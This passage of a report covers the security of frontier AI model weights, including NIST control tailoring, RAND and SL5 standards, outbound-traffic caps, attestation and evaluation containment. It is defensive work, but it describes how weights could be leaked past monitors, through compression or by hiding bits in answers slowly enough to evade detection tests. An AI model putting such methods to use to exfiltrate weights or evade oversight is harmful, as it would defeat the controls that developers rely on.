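NIST published the draft on July 27, 2026, and accepted comments until September 25. In late August, NIST's page for Guo and Tomlinson listed only the July version. NIST could still change how the draft allocates duties before issuing a final version, which private companies would have to follow only if a contract or law required it.

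### Provider types in the AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, instead gives guidance in its AI Controls Matrix according to a company's role in supplying AI. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) define a model provider as a company that develops, trains and distributes models that others build on. An AI developer fits this description whether or not it owns a data centre.

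The matrix has 18 domains, from audit to the management of users' devices. For each control, the guidelines give advice for all types of provider, then additional advice for model providers. Under the control on audit policy, for instance, every provider has to define roles, get management approval and review the policy at least once a year. A model provider's policy also has to cover model development, including the choice of training data, the training process and testing.

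Another control calls for an independent assessment at least once a year. The Cloud Security Alliance limits each provider's assessment to the components, processes and data that provider is responsible for. This helps when one company inherits controls from another. A business that builds an application on another company's model can rely on the developer's assessment of the model and concentrate on its own software, but it still has to make sure that the two assessments together cover every component.

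The division is less clear in other audit controls. For independent assessments, legal compliance and audit management, the section for model providers repeats the shared advice almost word for word. This repetition does little harm in auditing, because most companies need similar audit plans. It would be a more serious problem for encryption keys or access to weights, where a developer and its cloud provider have to do different things.

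| Scheme | Parties | What it tells a developer | What the developer still has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-37 and SP 800-53 | Common control provider, system owner and authorising officials | How one party can rely on another's control | Who provides each control |
| Draft SP 800-239 | Operator, tenant or user, and model owner | What each party needs to protect | Who carries out each measure |
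| AI Controls Matrix | Model provider and other types of provider | What is expected of a company in its role | Which team in the company does the work |

A developer that rents its data centres could use the matrix to negotiate with other companies and NIST's process to assign the remaining work to its own teams. The contract would need to record the result for each control, because none of the three schemes does that for a particular pair of companies.

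### Sharing a control between copies of the same weights

For model weights, a common control can be safer than separate controls, even though it creates a single point of failure. Suppose a training cluster, a research cluster and an inference service each hold a full copy of the same weights. Each system depends on one control, and attackers have an illustrative 2 per cent chance of defeating that control in a given year.

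If the three systems have separate controls that fail independently, the chance that all three controls hold is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 94.1 per cent, so the chance that at least one fails is about 5.9 per cent. The chance that all three fail is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0008 per cent. If the systems share one control, they are either all safe or all exposed.

| | Three independent controls | One common control |
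|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one system is exposed | 5.9% | 2% |
| Chance that all three systems are exposed | 0.0008% | 2% |
| Average number of exposed systems per year | 0.06 | 0.06 |

A thief needs only one copy of the weights, and losing two more does little further damage, so the first row matters most. Sharing the control cuts the risk of theft by about two thirds. The average number of exposed systems stays the same because the common control fails less often but affects three systems each time.

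For other kinds of harm, independent controls are better. If the shared key service breaks down, all three systems may be unable to load their weights, so a developer that needs at least one of them to keep working would prefer separate services. Independent controls are also better if each system holds something different, such as weights, customer data and unreleased research, because a failure of the common control would expose all of it. NIST similarly warns that a supplier's service whose risk is acceptable in one system may pose an unacceptable risk when an organisation uses it everywhere.

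The calculation also assumes that the shared control is no weaker than the separate ones and no more attractive to attackers. Specialists may run a central service better than three busy teams could run their own. But because the central service supports all three systems, it may have more administrators and more connections that an attacker can exploit. Attackers also have more reason to spend time and money on a service that gives access to all three systems. In this example, the common control protects better against theft as long as its chance of failure stays below 5.9 per cent, almost three times the original figure.

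Separate controls are also rarely fully independent. Three teams may buy the same product, hire the same contractor or copy the same faulty settings. The more often the controls fail together, the closer the 5.9 per cent gets to 2 per cent, and the less the developer gains by sharing.

### Two defensive layers with one identity service

Sharing has the opposite effect when an attacker must get through several controls to reach one copy. Suppose staff at a weight store must sign in to reach the storage network and need a separate approval to decrypt a file. If each control has a 2 per cent chance of failure and the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04 per cent.

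Suppose both layers rely on the same identity service, which has a 2 per cent chance of failure. An attacker who controls that service can sign in as an employee and then approve the decryption as that employee's manager. Even if the layers have no other weaknesses, the chance of a breach is 2 per cent, 50 times as high as with independent layers.

Strengthening the identity service helps, but it does not restore the full benefit of two layers. If the service's chance of failure falls to 0.5 per cent and each layer still has an independent 2 per cent chance of failing for other reasons, the total chance of a breach is 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.02 × 0.02, or about 0.54 per cent. That is still more than 13 times the figure for two fully independent layers, and nearly all of it comes from the shared service.

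A shared control can undermine the independent security layers that RAND calls for from SL3 upwards. A developer might count two different security products as two layers even though both accept the same sign-on. An attacker who has taken over the sign-on service would get past both.

The developer can keep one identity service for all its systems and still make the second layer independent. It could require approvers to use hardware keys that another team issues and that the decryption software checks directly. The process for replacing a lost key needs the same separation. If the help desk sends a replacement to anybody who signs in through the identity service, an attacker who controls that service can get one.

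## System-specific and hybrid controls

Some controls have to fit the system they protect. For example, a limit on outgoing data that would stop theft from a research cluster would also cut off most customers of a public API. Each system's owner therefore builds and runs these controls, but the developer first has to define the boundaries between systems.

### How a boundary settles who owns a control

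A system boundary encloses a set of components, such as servers, storage, software and network equipment. NIST calls it an authorisation boundary because a senior official authorises everything inside it together. Under the definition in SP 800-37, quoted in Rise8's *Policy*, these components make up the system and generally have the same direct management. *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems*, a set of unofficial notes on NIST's process, adds that the authorising official sets the boundary based on mission, management or budget, with advice from the system's owner.

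A system's owner can order changes to components inside the system's boundary but can only ask for changes to those outside it. The boundary therefore determines who is responsible for a control, even when the hardware and software are the same. Suppose a gateway passes customers' queries to the inference servers and limits how many they can send. If the gateway is inside the inference service's boundary, the inference team sets the limit and is responsible for it. If the network group runs the gateway as part of its own system, the inference team inherits the limit and has to check that it suits the model.

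A developer can draw a system's boundary too wide or too narrow. If one system covers training, inference and evaluation, its owner is responsible for teams that he or she doesn't manage. Treating every server as a separate system means staff spend their time documenting connections, and the two owners at each connection may each expect the other to act. A workable rule is to include a component in a team's system if that team can change it without asking anyone else.

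### The same weights in three environments

A training cluster, an inference service and an evaluation environment may all hold the same model weights but differ in almost every other way that matters for security.

| | Training cluster | Inference service | Evaluation environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Users** | A small group of engineers | Customers and staff, through an API | Testers, and often the model itself when it runs programs |
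| **Connections** | Very fast links between chips, few links outside | Constant traffic with the internet | None, or imitations of outside services |
| **Rate of change** | Stable software during a run, while the weights keep changing | Fixed weights, frequent software updates | New tests and tools, sometimes daily |
| **A control that must fit** | A limit on who may start or change a run | Query limits and checks on answers | A block on outgoing connections |

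RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, a general list for AI systems, includes the limit on who may start or change a training run. The inference service doesn't need this limit because its customers never train anything.

The weights are also exposed differently in training and inference, according to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in the memory of AI chips. During training, the weights are transient and stay on tightly controlled machines. Inference software keeps them in large continuous blocks of memory and reads them repeatedly in a predictable order. On shared machines, other tenants or someone tapping the connections between chips may be able to intercept the weights without disturbing the service.

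Many evaluations need only the model's answers, so their environment can query an inference server without holding the weights. The environment's owner is still responsible for containing the model's actions. Tests that modify the model or examine its internal workings need the weights and belong in a more restricted system.

### Narrow interfaces and isolated workloads

A narrow interface lets outside programs send queries to the model and receive answers, but gives them no command for opening the weights file. Limiting the commands the interface accepts also leaves an intruder fewer to misuse.

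The most detailed plan of this kind comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies on RAND's highest security level. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft, puts every system that needs direct access to the weights inside a "Weight Enclave". Training, inference, fine-tuning and research on the model's internal workings take place there. The enclave runs only programs that staff have tested and cryptographically signed. Researchers normally type commands and see the results as they go, but the standard does not allow this inside the enclave.

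That rule would slow research considerably, so the draft keeps most research outside the enclave. For example, experiments that a protected model designs and runs take place on confined machines elsewhere on the company's isolated network. The developer can then allow quick changes to the experimental system while requiring slow, careful changes in the enclave. This works only if the experiments don't need the protected weights.

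Each enclave must stay in one building, and no network may connect it directly to another enclave. Staff must carry any transfer above the outbound limit on encrypted physical media. An inference service could copy its weights to a second site once and keep running, but a training run spread over several data centres has to exchange updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues concede that their rule may make such training infeasible, and they list this as an open question.

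NIST allows a shared firewall to protect an area wider than one system's boundary. The enclave might therefore inherit the company's outer firewall as a common control, but it still needs its own boundary inside that firewall, because the outer firewall does not stop an intruder who already has a research account.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes building the narrow interface into hardware. The chip would perform only the operations needed for inference, with no general-purpose commands that an attacker could use to copy the weights. It would also have to resist physical attacks by states, which existing standards for tamper resistance do not explicitly cover. Leading firms estimate that developing this will take 18 months to four years.

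Even when the list of permitted operations is short, an attacker may combine several individually harmless ones to leak data. Thiergart and colleagues report that current chips have no mechanism to prevent this. They suggest either firmware that accepts operations only in an approved order or larger fixed operations that engineers have checked as a whole.

### Limits on outbound data

A cap on outgoing data can protect model weights that are far larger than the answers a system needs to send. The owner sets a rate that lets the answers through but makes stealing the weights take months or years, even if nobody notices the intruder. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap, because an intruder with administrator rights could change a software setting.

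Suppose the weights take up 1 terabyte (8 trillion bits) and the enclave can send out at most 1 megabit (1 million bits) per second.

- 8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000 bits per second = 8,000,000 seconds
- 8,000,000 seconds ÷ 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 93 days

A thief who used the whole link without interruption would therefore need about three months. If the developer expects the model to stay valuable for two years and wants the theft to take that long, the cap would have to be about 127 kilobits per second, since two years is about 63 million seconds. At roughly four bytes per token, that still allows about 4,000 tokens of plain text per second, which may be enough for a research group.

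This is a best case for the defender. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) found that compression could shorten a theft from months to days, so the cap needs a wide margin. The cap must also apply to the whole enclave. If 100 servers were each allowed 1 megabit per second, together they could send out the full terabyte in about 22 hours.

Links inside the enclave have to be much faster. According to VentureBeat, the chips in one rack of Nvidia's Rubin system can exchange 260 terabytes per second in total, enough to move the example's weights in about four milliseconds. A cap is therefore useful at the enclave's edge, but the same cap between the chips would make the machines unusable.

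*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an example with a much lower rate. It estimates that sending a model with 70 billion parameters at 5 kilobits per second would take over three years. The proposal tolerates such slow leaks because blocking every leak would be far more expensive. Thiergart and colleagues do not specify values for their own thresholds, since the right figure depends on the model's size and the attacker.

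A public inference service cannot use so low a cap. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that providers often send and receive hundreds of gigabytes a day, while the 1-megabit link carries only about 11. An intruder could also hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. To detect this, the paper proposes having a separate server recompute a sample of answers with the same random seed and look for words the model would not have produced. In its example, an intruder could extract a 1-terabyte model in about a day through 1,000 gigabytes of daily traffic, and checking would stretch this to more than 200 days.

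Checking is less effective against an attacker who knows the seed and leaks very slowly. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) presents a test that staff can consult after every answer without the risk of a false alarm growing over time. The test missed some attacks that sent only a few hundredths of a bit per token, even after 250 answers. That rate may be too slow to leak a whole model, but it is fast enough to leak a small secret such as an encryption key, which is only a few dozen bytes long. Neither a cap nor output checks can reliably prevent such a leak, so the owner has to store the key where the inference software cannot read it.

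### Encryption during processing

A chip has to decrypt a model's weights before it can compute with them, so encrypted storage doesn't protect a model in use. With confidential computing, as the security company Irregular describes it, the decrypted weights exist only inside a protected part of the hardware called a trusted execution environment.

The key service needs proof that it is dealing with such an environment before it releases the decryption key. Hardware attestation provides this proof in several steps:

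1. The server starts, and its hardware records a fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
2. The chip signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer built into it.
3. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
4. If everything matches, the service sends the decryption key in a form that only this environment can read.
5. The environment decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

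NVIDIA, which sells chips with this feature, describes the same principle of releasing keys only after attestation. The key service can be a common control, but the list of approved software has to come from the system's owner, who knows which version the servers should run. After each update, the owner must add the new version's fingerprint and remove the old one. If the old one stays on the list, an attacker could start a genuine but outdated version with a known flaw and still receive the key.

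Attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is free of mistakes. An approved inference program that can write its memory to a log would pass every step and could still leak the weights.

The hardware also has gaps. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor for memory isolation and code checks, and that commercial designs aren't meant to defend against physical attacks. They want the AI chip to control its own memory, so that the memory stays protected even if an attacker takes over the rest of the server. *CloakLM* breaks up the weights and shuffles their physical positions to counter an attacker who has already reached the chip's memory.

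A single requirement to encrypt weights during processing could also need a different control on each kind of chip, and a substitute where the hardware cannot meet it. The newsletter writer elsiejang1 reported in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing, and that Anthropic runs its models on TPUs, Amazon chips and NVIDIA chips.

### RAND's secure inference data centres

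RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes an SL5 facility for running trained models, a level RAND considered impossible in 2024. The design combines strict partitioning with one-way data links and formally verified protocols. It shows how far an owner can take system-specific controls by building the whole data centre around one task.

Partitioning divides the facility into separate areas, so that an intruder in one does not automatically reach the next. Data diodes are hardware links that can send data in only one direction. A service that answers queries needs at least one link in and one link out, but an intruder cannot use either link alone for ordinary two-way communication with a machine. The outgoing link could still carry stolen weights, so a diode does not replace a cap or a check on outgoing data.

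Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a component behaves as its specification requires. Engineers can prove this for a small protocol that moves messages between partitions, but they can hardly do so for a full operating system with millions of lines of code. This is one reason RAND insists on minimal, purpose-built features. The proof also covers only what the specification states, so if the engineers forgot to rule out a certain kind of message, the protocol could pass it on and still meet its specification.

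*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes a similar design exercise that Comer took part in for RAND. The design started from the losses the data centre had to prevent and left out every unnecessary step and feature. It tolerates delays and interruptions, keeps its software fixed, and has no networking. Few people work on site, and the design restricts what anyone may bring in. Comer and Young conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre offers limited benefit.

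These choices block many routes of attack, but they also take away much of what customers expect from an AI service. Users have to wait for answers, the model cannot search the web, and engineers cannot quickly add a feature or repair a fault because the software is fixed. RAND accepts that the constraints limit general use and recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

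RAND says developers can build such facilities today with proven technologies, and recommends detailed design and prototypes as the next step. The claim is plausible for the individual components, since data diodes and formal verification already exist. Until someone builds a prototype, there will be no real evidence that the complete facility would withstand a top-priority state operation. The proposal covers only trained models, so a developer would still have to protect the cluster that trained them.

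### Incident response and patching as hybrid controls

Incident response shows how a hybrid control divides into common and system-specific parts. NIST allows separate procedures for individual systems alongside a company-wide policy, according to *Incident Response*, an online copy of the control family. A central team can investigate a break-in on any system, but only the owner of a training cluster knows how to stop a training run without losing its progress.

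Patching, meaning the repair of known flaws in software, divides in much the same way. A developer could write out the two splits as follows:

| Duty | Central team | System's owner |
|---|---|---|
| **Incident: prepare** | Writes the policy and keeps investigators on call | Writes and rehearses a shutdown procedure |
| **Incident: detect** | Watches alerts from every system | Supplies the records and a description of normal traffic |
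| **Incident: contain** | Declares the incident and orders a disconnection | Disconnects the system within an agreed time |
| **Incident: recover** | Replaces stolen credentials and keeps the evidence | Checks that nobody has altered the weights, then restarts |
| **Patch: find** | Tracks new flaws and rates their urgency | Keeps a list of the software the system runs |
| **Patch: install** | Supplies the patch and sets a deadline | Tests and installs it, or asks for an exception |
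| **Patch: confirm** | Scans the system after the deadline | Fixes whatever the scan finds |

Containment is the duty most likely to cause a dispute. The central team may want to disconnect the public API in the middle of the night, when the service's owner is asleep and thousands of customers are using it. The developer should decide in advance when the team may act alone, and that decision should depend partly on the outbound cap. A thief would need about three months to take the example's terabyte over its 1-megabit link, so spending an hour finding the owner adds little risk. At a service that sends out 300 gigabytes a day, a thief could take the same terabyte in just over three days, or sooner with compression.

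Patch deadlines also have to reflect the system. An inference team can update a few servers at a time while the others keep working. A training team may have to save a checkpoint and stop the whole run, so it will want to wait for a planned pause. Testers can often delete their environment and rebuild it from a corrected copy. In a Weight Enclave, staff have to test and sign the patch before installing it. This delay is safer when the enclave accepts few connections, because an attacker has fewer ways to reach the flaw.

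RAND's controls for deployed weights include regular scanning and patching, and integrity checks that compare the weights with a stored fingerprint. As with its 2024 measures, RAND leaves it to each developer to assign the work.

### Weights on a customer's hardware

Some customers want a model to run on machines they control, for instance to keep data in their own country. Under the rule about direct management, the servers then fall inside the customer's boundary. The customer hires the administrators, installs the patches and guards the building. The developer owns the weights but cannot order changes to these servers.

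The developer can keep control of the decryption key. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a specification from the company OPAQUE. The weights stay encrypted until the customer's hardware proves through attestation that it meets conditions the developer has signed. A key broker sends a single-use challenge, so nobody can reuse an old proof, and releases the key to that particular workload. The developer can withdraw access later if the conditions change.

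This makes access to the weights a hybrid control shared by two companies. The developer sets the conditions and can run the broker inside its own boundary, while the customer has to keep the hardware and software in the approved state. Similarly, under FedRAMP's guidance for cloud services, a boundary diagram should include components that the customer controls. Both companies' security plans should therefore show the customer's servers and describe the same division of duties.

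The customer also has reason to distrust the developer. NVIDIA notes that data owners cannot be sure that a model provider won't misuse or leak their data during inference. A customer might therefore block every outgoing connection except the one to the key broker, which the model needs in order to start. This would also help keep the model weights from leaving the customer's environment.

OPAQUE reports that it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers. The public test suite provides weaker evidence because its 91 checks use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of the AI chip. Passing them confirms the logic but not the security of a particular machine.

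Physical attacks are the greatest weakness. Help Net Security notes that a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from an untouched chip or from an attacker who has extracted the chip's key. A customer has the machine in its own building and can take as long as it likes to attack it. Withdrawing the key does not help once somebody has copied the decrypted weights. A developer should therefore send a customer only models whose theft it could tolerate, unless it trusts that customer to guard the hardware as well as it would. A contract can add penalties and inspections, but these depend on somebody discovering the copy.

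### An evaluation environment run by a contractor

A developer may hire a specialist company to test whether a model can, for example, break into computer systems. If the contractor runs the test machines, those machines are inside the contractor's boundary. The weights can stay with the developer, whose inference server answers the contractor's queries. A theft from the contractor would then expose test results and perhaps an access credential, but not the weights.

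The model's actions still take place on the contractor's machines. When the model outputs a request to run a program or open a connection, the contractor's software carries it out. The developer cannot block that connection at its own boundary because the traffic never passes through it. Misconfigured test environments led to real incidents in 2026.

Under AC-4, NIST's control on information flow, organisations that transfer information between them may need to agree on how they will enforce limits on that flow. For an evaluation, the agreement could make the contractor responsible for blocking outgoing connections and the developer for approving the design. Before each test, the contractor would try to reach an outside address from the environment and send the developer the result. The contractor would repeat this check after every change of tools to catch any setting that someone had loosened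 for convenience.

Incident response is also a hybrid control. The contractor can see what the model is doing on the test machines, and the developer can stop the model by refusing further queries. Each needs the other's emergency contact details and permission to act without waiting for a reply. Refusing queries would not stop a program the model has already started, so the contractor must also be able to shut down the machines.

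## Baselines, overlays and tailoring for AI developers

Besides assigning owners to controls, an AI developer has to decide which controls it needs and how strict each one should be. Under NIST's approach, the developer starts from a baseline and adjusts it to its own organisation and systems, which NIST calls tailoring. It can also use an overlay, a version of the catalogue that somebody else has adapted to a technology, sector or threat. NIST, RAND and the SL5 Task Force have each started adapting SP 800-53 to AI, with different attackers and readers in mind.

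### Choosing a baseline

An organisation chooses among NIST's security baselines according to how much harm a failure would cause. It rates the harm from losing confidentiality, integrity and availability separately, as low if the harm would be limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic. The highest of the three ratings determines the baseline. A store holding the weights of a model that could help someone build a weapon would need the High baseline, even if the store could be offline for a day without much trouble. The weights of a less capable model might need only the Moderate one.

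The rating does not depend on who the attacker is. One developer may mainly face opportunistic criminals and another a foreign intelligence service, but if both rate their systems as High, they start from the same list of controls.

Organisations can begin tailoring before they consider a particular system. The Department of Commerce's *Security and Privacy Assessment and Authorization Handbook* (2025) lists tailored baselines, along with identifying common controls, among the steps that prepare the whole organisation. An online copy of older NIST guidance, *tailoring baseline security controls*, also allows tailoring for one line of business or one system. At every level, authorising officials approve the changes before anyone implements the controls.

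An AI developer should probably tailor its control baseline once for all systems that hold model weights. If each system's owner tailored it separately, the owner of a research cluster could drop a control that the owner of the main weight store keeps, and a thief would then target the cluster.

### Boundary protection for a weight store

NIST's baseline document, SP 800-53B, lists six tailoring steps. Boundary protection, control SC-7 in the catalogue, shows what each one does. SC-7 has three parts:

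- Monitor and control communications at the system's external connections and at important internal ones.
- Put publicly accessible components on subnetworks that are physically or logically separate from the internal network.
- Connect to outside networks only through managed interfaces, such as gateways and firewalls.

Suppose a developer has given its weight store a Moderate rating and is adapting SC-7 to it.

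**Designating common controls** comes first because it reduces the remaining work. The company's network group already runs a firewall around all company systems, so the store can inherit it. The store also needs its own gateway inside that firewall, which makes SC-7 a hybrid control.

**Scoping** removes requirements that have nothing to apply to. The store has no publicly accessible components, so its owner marks the second part of SC-7 as not applicable and records the reason. Thiergart and colleagues do the same in the SL5 standard because their isolated network has no public components. That reason no longer holds if someone later connects a public download page to the store. Scoping also lets an organisation weaken controls that serve only availability if it rated availability lower than confidentiality. High cost alone does not justify removing a control, because the control still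 applies.

The owner may need to choose compensating controls if, for example, the store's old gateway cannot monitor traffic properly and its replacement is four months away. Until then, the owner could disconnect the store from other networks and have staff carry approved transfers on encrypted disks. The authorising official would have to decide whether this gives comparable protection.

**Setting parameter values** is unnecessary for SC-7 because scoping has already removed its only parameter, the choice between physical and logical separation. This step matters a great deal for other controls. For example, the catalogue leaves organisations to decide how often to repeat background checks, and Thiergart and colleagues set the interval at 18 months for staff with the least sensitive access and 13 months for those with the most.

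**Add controls.** A firewall could satisfy SC-7 and still let encrypted traffic flow at full speed to an approved address. A thief who controlled that address could take the weights. The owner therefore adds SC-7(10), which requires the organisation to prevent the unauthorised removal of information and to test whether it can. This enhancement leaves the frequency of the tests blank, so the owner has to return to the previous step and fill it in. The owner also adds SC-7(21), an enhancement that isolates chosen components from the rest of the network.

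**Specifying the implementation.** SC-7(10) doesn't prescribe a way to prevent theft. A developer could claim to meet it with software that scans outgoing messages for the names of weight files, which a thief could defeat by renaming the file. The owner instead specifies a hardware limit on all outgoing traffic. For the earlier example of a 1-terabyte model that should take two years to steal, the limit is about 127 kilobits per second. At that speed, a 100-megabyte (800-million-bit) dummy file should take about an hour and three quarters to leave the store, so the limit has failed if the file arrives sooner.

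| Catalogue requirement | Version for the weight store | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor and control communications (SC-7) | A company firewall outside, and a gateway that records every transfer inside | Network group for the firewall, store's owner for the gateway |
| Separate public components (SC-7) | Not applicable while the store has none; check again before adding any connection | Store's owner |
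| Use managed interfaces only (SC-7) | All traffic leaves through the one gateway | Store's owner |
| Isolate chosen components (SC-7(21)) | The store has its own physical network | Store's owner |
| Prevent unauthorised removal (SC-7(10)) | Hardware limits total outgoing traffic to 127 kilobits per second | Store's owner |
| Test at a chosen frequency (SC-7(10)) | Send the dummy file every month and after each change to the gateway | Testers from outside the owner's team |

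Most of the protection against theft comes from the last two steps. A developer that chose the Moderate baseline and stopped there would have a firewall but no limit on outgoing data.

### NIST's overlays for AI systems

If every organisation tailored the catalogue to AI on its own, many would repeat the same work and some would do it badly. NIST's COSIS project, formerly COSAiS, is meant to give them shared overlays. In August 2025, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defined overlays as fully specified sets of controls, enhancements and guidance that result from tailoring a baseline. An annotated outline from NIST (2026), written for a January workshop, also allows an overlay to be developed independently of any baseline. The overlays are optional, and NIST suggests that organisations borrow as much or as little from them as they find useful.

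The project has five proposed use cases, which NIST plans to cover in four volumes after a general introduction:

| Use case | Planned volume |
|---|---|
| Using and fine-tuning predictive AI, such as software that forecasts equipment failures | 8605A |
| Adapting and using generative AI, such as a chat assistant | 8605B |
| Security controls for AI developers | 8605C |
| Using a single AI agent, meaning a system that acts with limited supervision | 8605D |
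| Using several agents that work together | 8605D |

Four of the five use cases are for organisations that use AI, including those that adapt a model to their own needs. The fifth is for companies that develop the models. For these developers, NIST proposes to map the catalogue's controls to SP 800-218A, its guide to secure software development for generative AI and powerful general-purpose models, and to AI 800-1, its draft on managing the misuse of such models. NIST describes this mapping as "resources pending".

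The schedule has slipped. NIST first aimed to publish a draft of the first use case early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, NIST moved the target to the third quarter, which ended in June 2026, and planned to finish the whole series in 2027 if resources allow. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still had the January outline but no draft for developers when NIST updated it on October 20, 2026. The project's new name follows an executive order of September 29.

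### What the January outline takes for granted

The January outline covers predictive AI, but it shows how NIST intends to build the series. NIST starts with its own list of known attacks on AI systems and matches them to controls. It then identifies the controls that organisations should already have, and tailors the controls it selects to two example uses, predicting equipment failures and screening job applicants.

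NIST assumes that the user's AI systems are rated Moderate and that the Moderate baseline is already in place. It also assumes a working security programme with organisation-wide policies and procedures. The overlay therefore relies on the governance controls without supplying them. NIST asked reviewers to comment on the Moderate assumption and intends to revisit it.

The outline may also list an enhancement without the base control it normally requires, because NIST assumes that the IT system underneath the AI already has that control. For example, the outline includes SC-7(10) but not SC-7. This keeps the overlay short, but it is risky if the company's firewall surrounds its offices and its AI runs in a rented data centre, because the enhancement would then extend a control that isn't there. A developer should check that each assumed control covers its AI system.

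The outline works through 11 controls and enhancements in detail and proposes 48 more. Six of the 11 are outside the Moderate baseline. NIST would add explanatory guidance to all 11 without changing the wording of any requirement, and would fill in a blank in only one, RA-5, which covers vulnerability scanning. It recommends scanning when a system goes into use, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals based on risk. Scanning after changes is sensible for AI systems because their software libraries change often.

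For least privilege (control AC-6), NIST suggests giving each training pipeline, inference service and monitoring agent its own identity, and limiting each to particular datasets and model files. If an intruder took over the inference service's account, logs would link the activity to that service, and the account could not read the training data.

NIST's treatment of SC-7(10) is much less suitable for a developer. The outline applies the control while a model is in use and under maintenance but not during training, on the assumption that a theft during training would have less impact and that ordinary IT methods could prevent it. That may be true for a company that fine-tunes a model to predict faults in its machines, but it would be a mistake at a frontier developer, where a late checkpoint is nearly as valuable as the finished model. The outline mostly addresses attackers who extract information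 through queries, while a developer must also stop someone from copying the model file. The overlay for developers will need different assumptions about the asset and when it is most at risk.

### Choosing controls by threat in SAFE-AI

Before NIST started its project, the US non-profit MITRE had tried to match AI threats to controls in the catalogue. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) uses ATLAS, MITRE's public collection of techniques for attacking AI systems. It divides each system into four elements: the environment (including networks, computing and storage), the AI platform (operating system and other software), the model, and the data used to train and tune the model. For each threat, it records which controls address the threat in each element and what risk remains.

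This arrangement can reveal gaps that are easy to miss in a plain list of controls. A developer might meet its access requirement on the storage servers but forget the software that loads the model. If the environment and the platform had separate entries, an assessor would have to ask about both. Kressel and colleagues say the guidance often differs between elements even when the control is the same.

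SAFE-AI also has a rule that helps classify weights. If a model changes after exposure to sensitive information, its owner must assume that the model now contains the information and protect it accordingly. A research team that fine-tunes a low-security model on confidential documents would have to move the new weights to a more secure system. If the model has not changed, exposure alone does not put the information into it.

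SAFE-AI leaves most of NIST's seven-step risk management process unchanged, adding guidance only to the steps for preparing the organisation, selecting controls and assessing them. One addition is to bring in AI specialists to help manage the risks. The paper is mainly for people who secure and assess systems that contain AI, and it assumes that most organisations get their models from others. A frontier developer would therefore find the method more useful than the particular choice of controls.

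### RAND's control set for SL3

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published on August 25, proposes 262 security controls adapted from SP 800-53 to protect model weights from theft by organised cybercriminals and insiders. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, and developers are supposed to be able to phase them in within six to 12 months.

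The set is about a quarter the size of the full catalogue, which has 1,014 controls and enhancements. Its size shows how much ordinary security a developer needs before it adds special measures for AI. It also gives an assessor more definite requirements to check than the lists in RAND's 2024 report do.

RAND's public summary gives the number and purpose of the controls but does not divide them into governance, common and system-specific controls or name their owners. A developer would have to make sure that each of the 262 has an owner before it could rely on the timeframe of six to 12 months. Building the shared services first would also make sense because the owner of a research cluster, for example, cannot finish its access controls until the company has a sign-on service that the cluster can use.

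In 2024, RAND named seven security priorities that it thought developers could achieve within a year, though none was widely implemented then. They included keeping all copies of model weights on a few monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and hiring outsiders to try to break in. The one-year estimate is for how quickly developers could achieve the priorities, and they may take longer.

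Some weak evidence suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Two unnamed people told the *Financial Times* this, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, a December 2026 Reuters story carried by Daily Sabah. Reuters could not verify the claim, and neither company immediately responded. The story doesn't say whether anyone had measured the companies against RAND's new controls or only against the general scale. If the sources are right, SL3 is within reach of the largest developers, but they had not clearly passed it.

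### The SL5 standard and its long lead times

The SL5 standard of March 2026 assumes far stronger attackers. Thiergart and colleagues describe an operation equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and access that a state has built up over decades. They mainly have in mind a company close to fully automating its AI research. Besides weights, the standard covers research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, as well as the model's inputs and outputs.

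The first draft includes only measures that developers must plan years ahead, mainly for buildings, hardware and staff. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. That is possible only if these slower measures are ready beforehand. A company can change a firewall rule in an afternoon, but a chip's security features have to be in the design before manufacturing begins, and a finished building is difficult to shield against radio signals.

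The draft contains 43 controls and enhancements from ten families:

| Family | Number | An example of what the draft adds |
|---|---|---|
| System and communications protection | 11 | Two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link between sites |
| Supply chain risk management | 9 | Tests on a sample of AI chips before the company accepts them |
| System and services acquisition | 5 | Security features written into contracts with chip makers |
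| System and information integrity | 5 | Chips that run only signed code |
| Access control | 4 | A separate area where new data waits for screening |
| Physical and environmental protection | 3 | Two authorised people present in secure areas at all times |
| Personnel security | 3 | Five sensitivity levels for every job |
| Configuration management | 1 | A list of approved software for systems with access to weights |
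| Identification and authentication | 1 | Chips that prove their identity to each other |
| Program management | 1 | Monitoring of staff that increases with their access |

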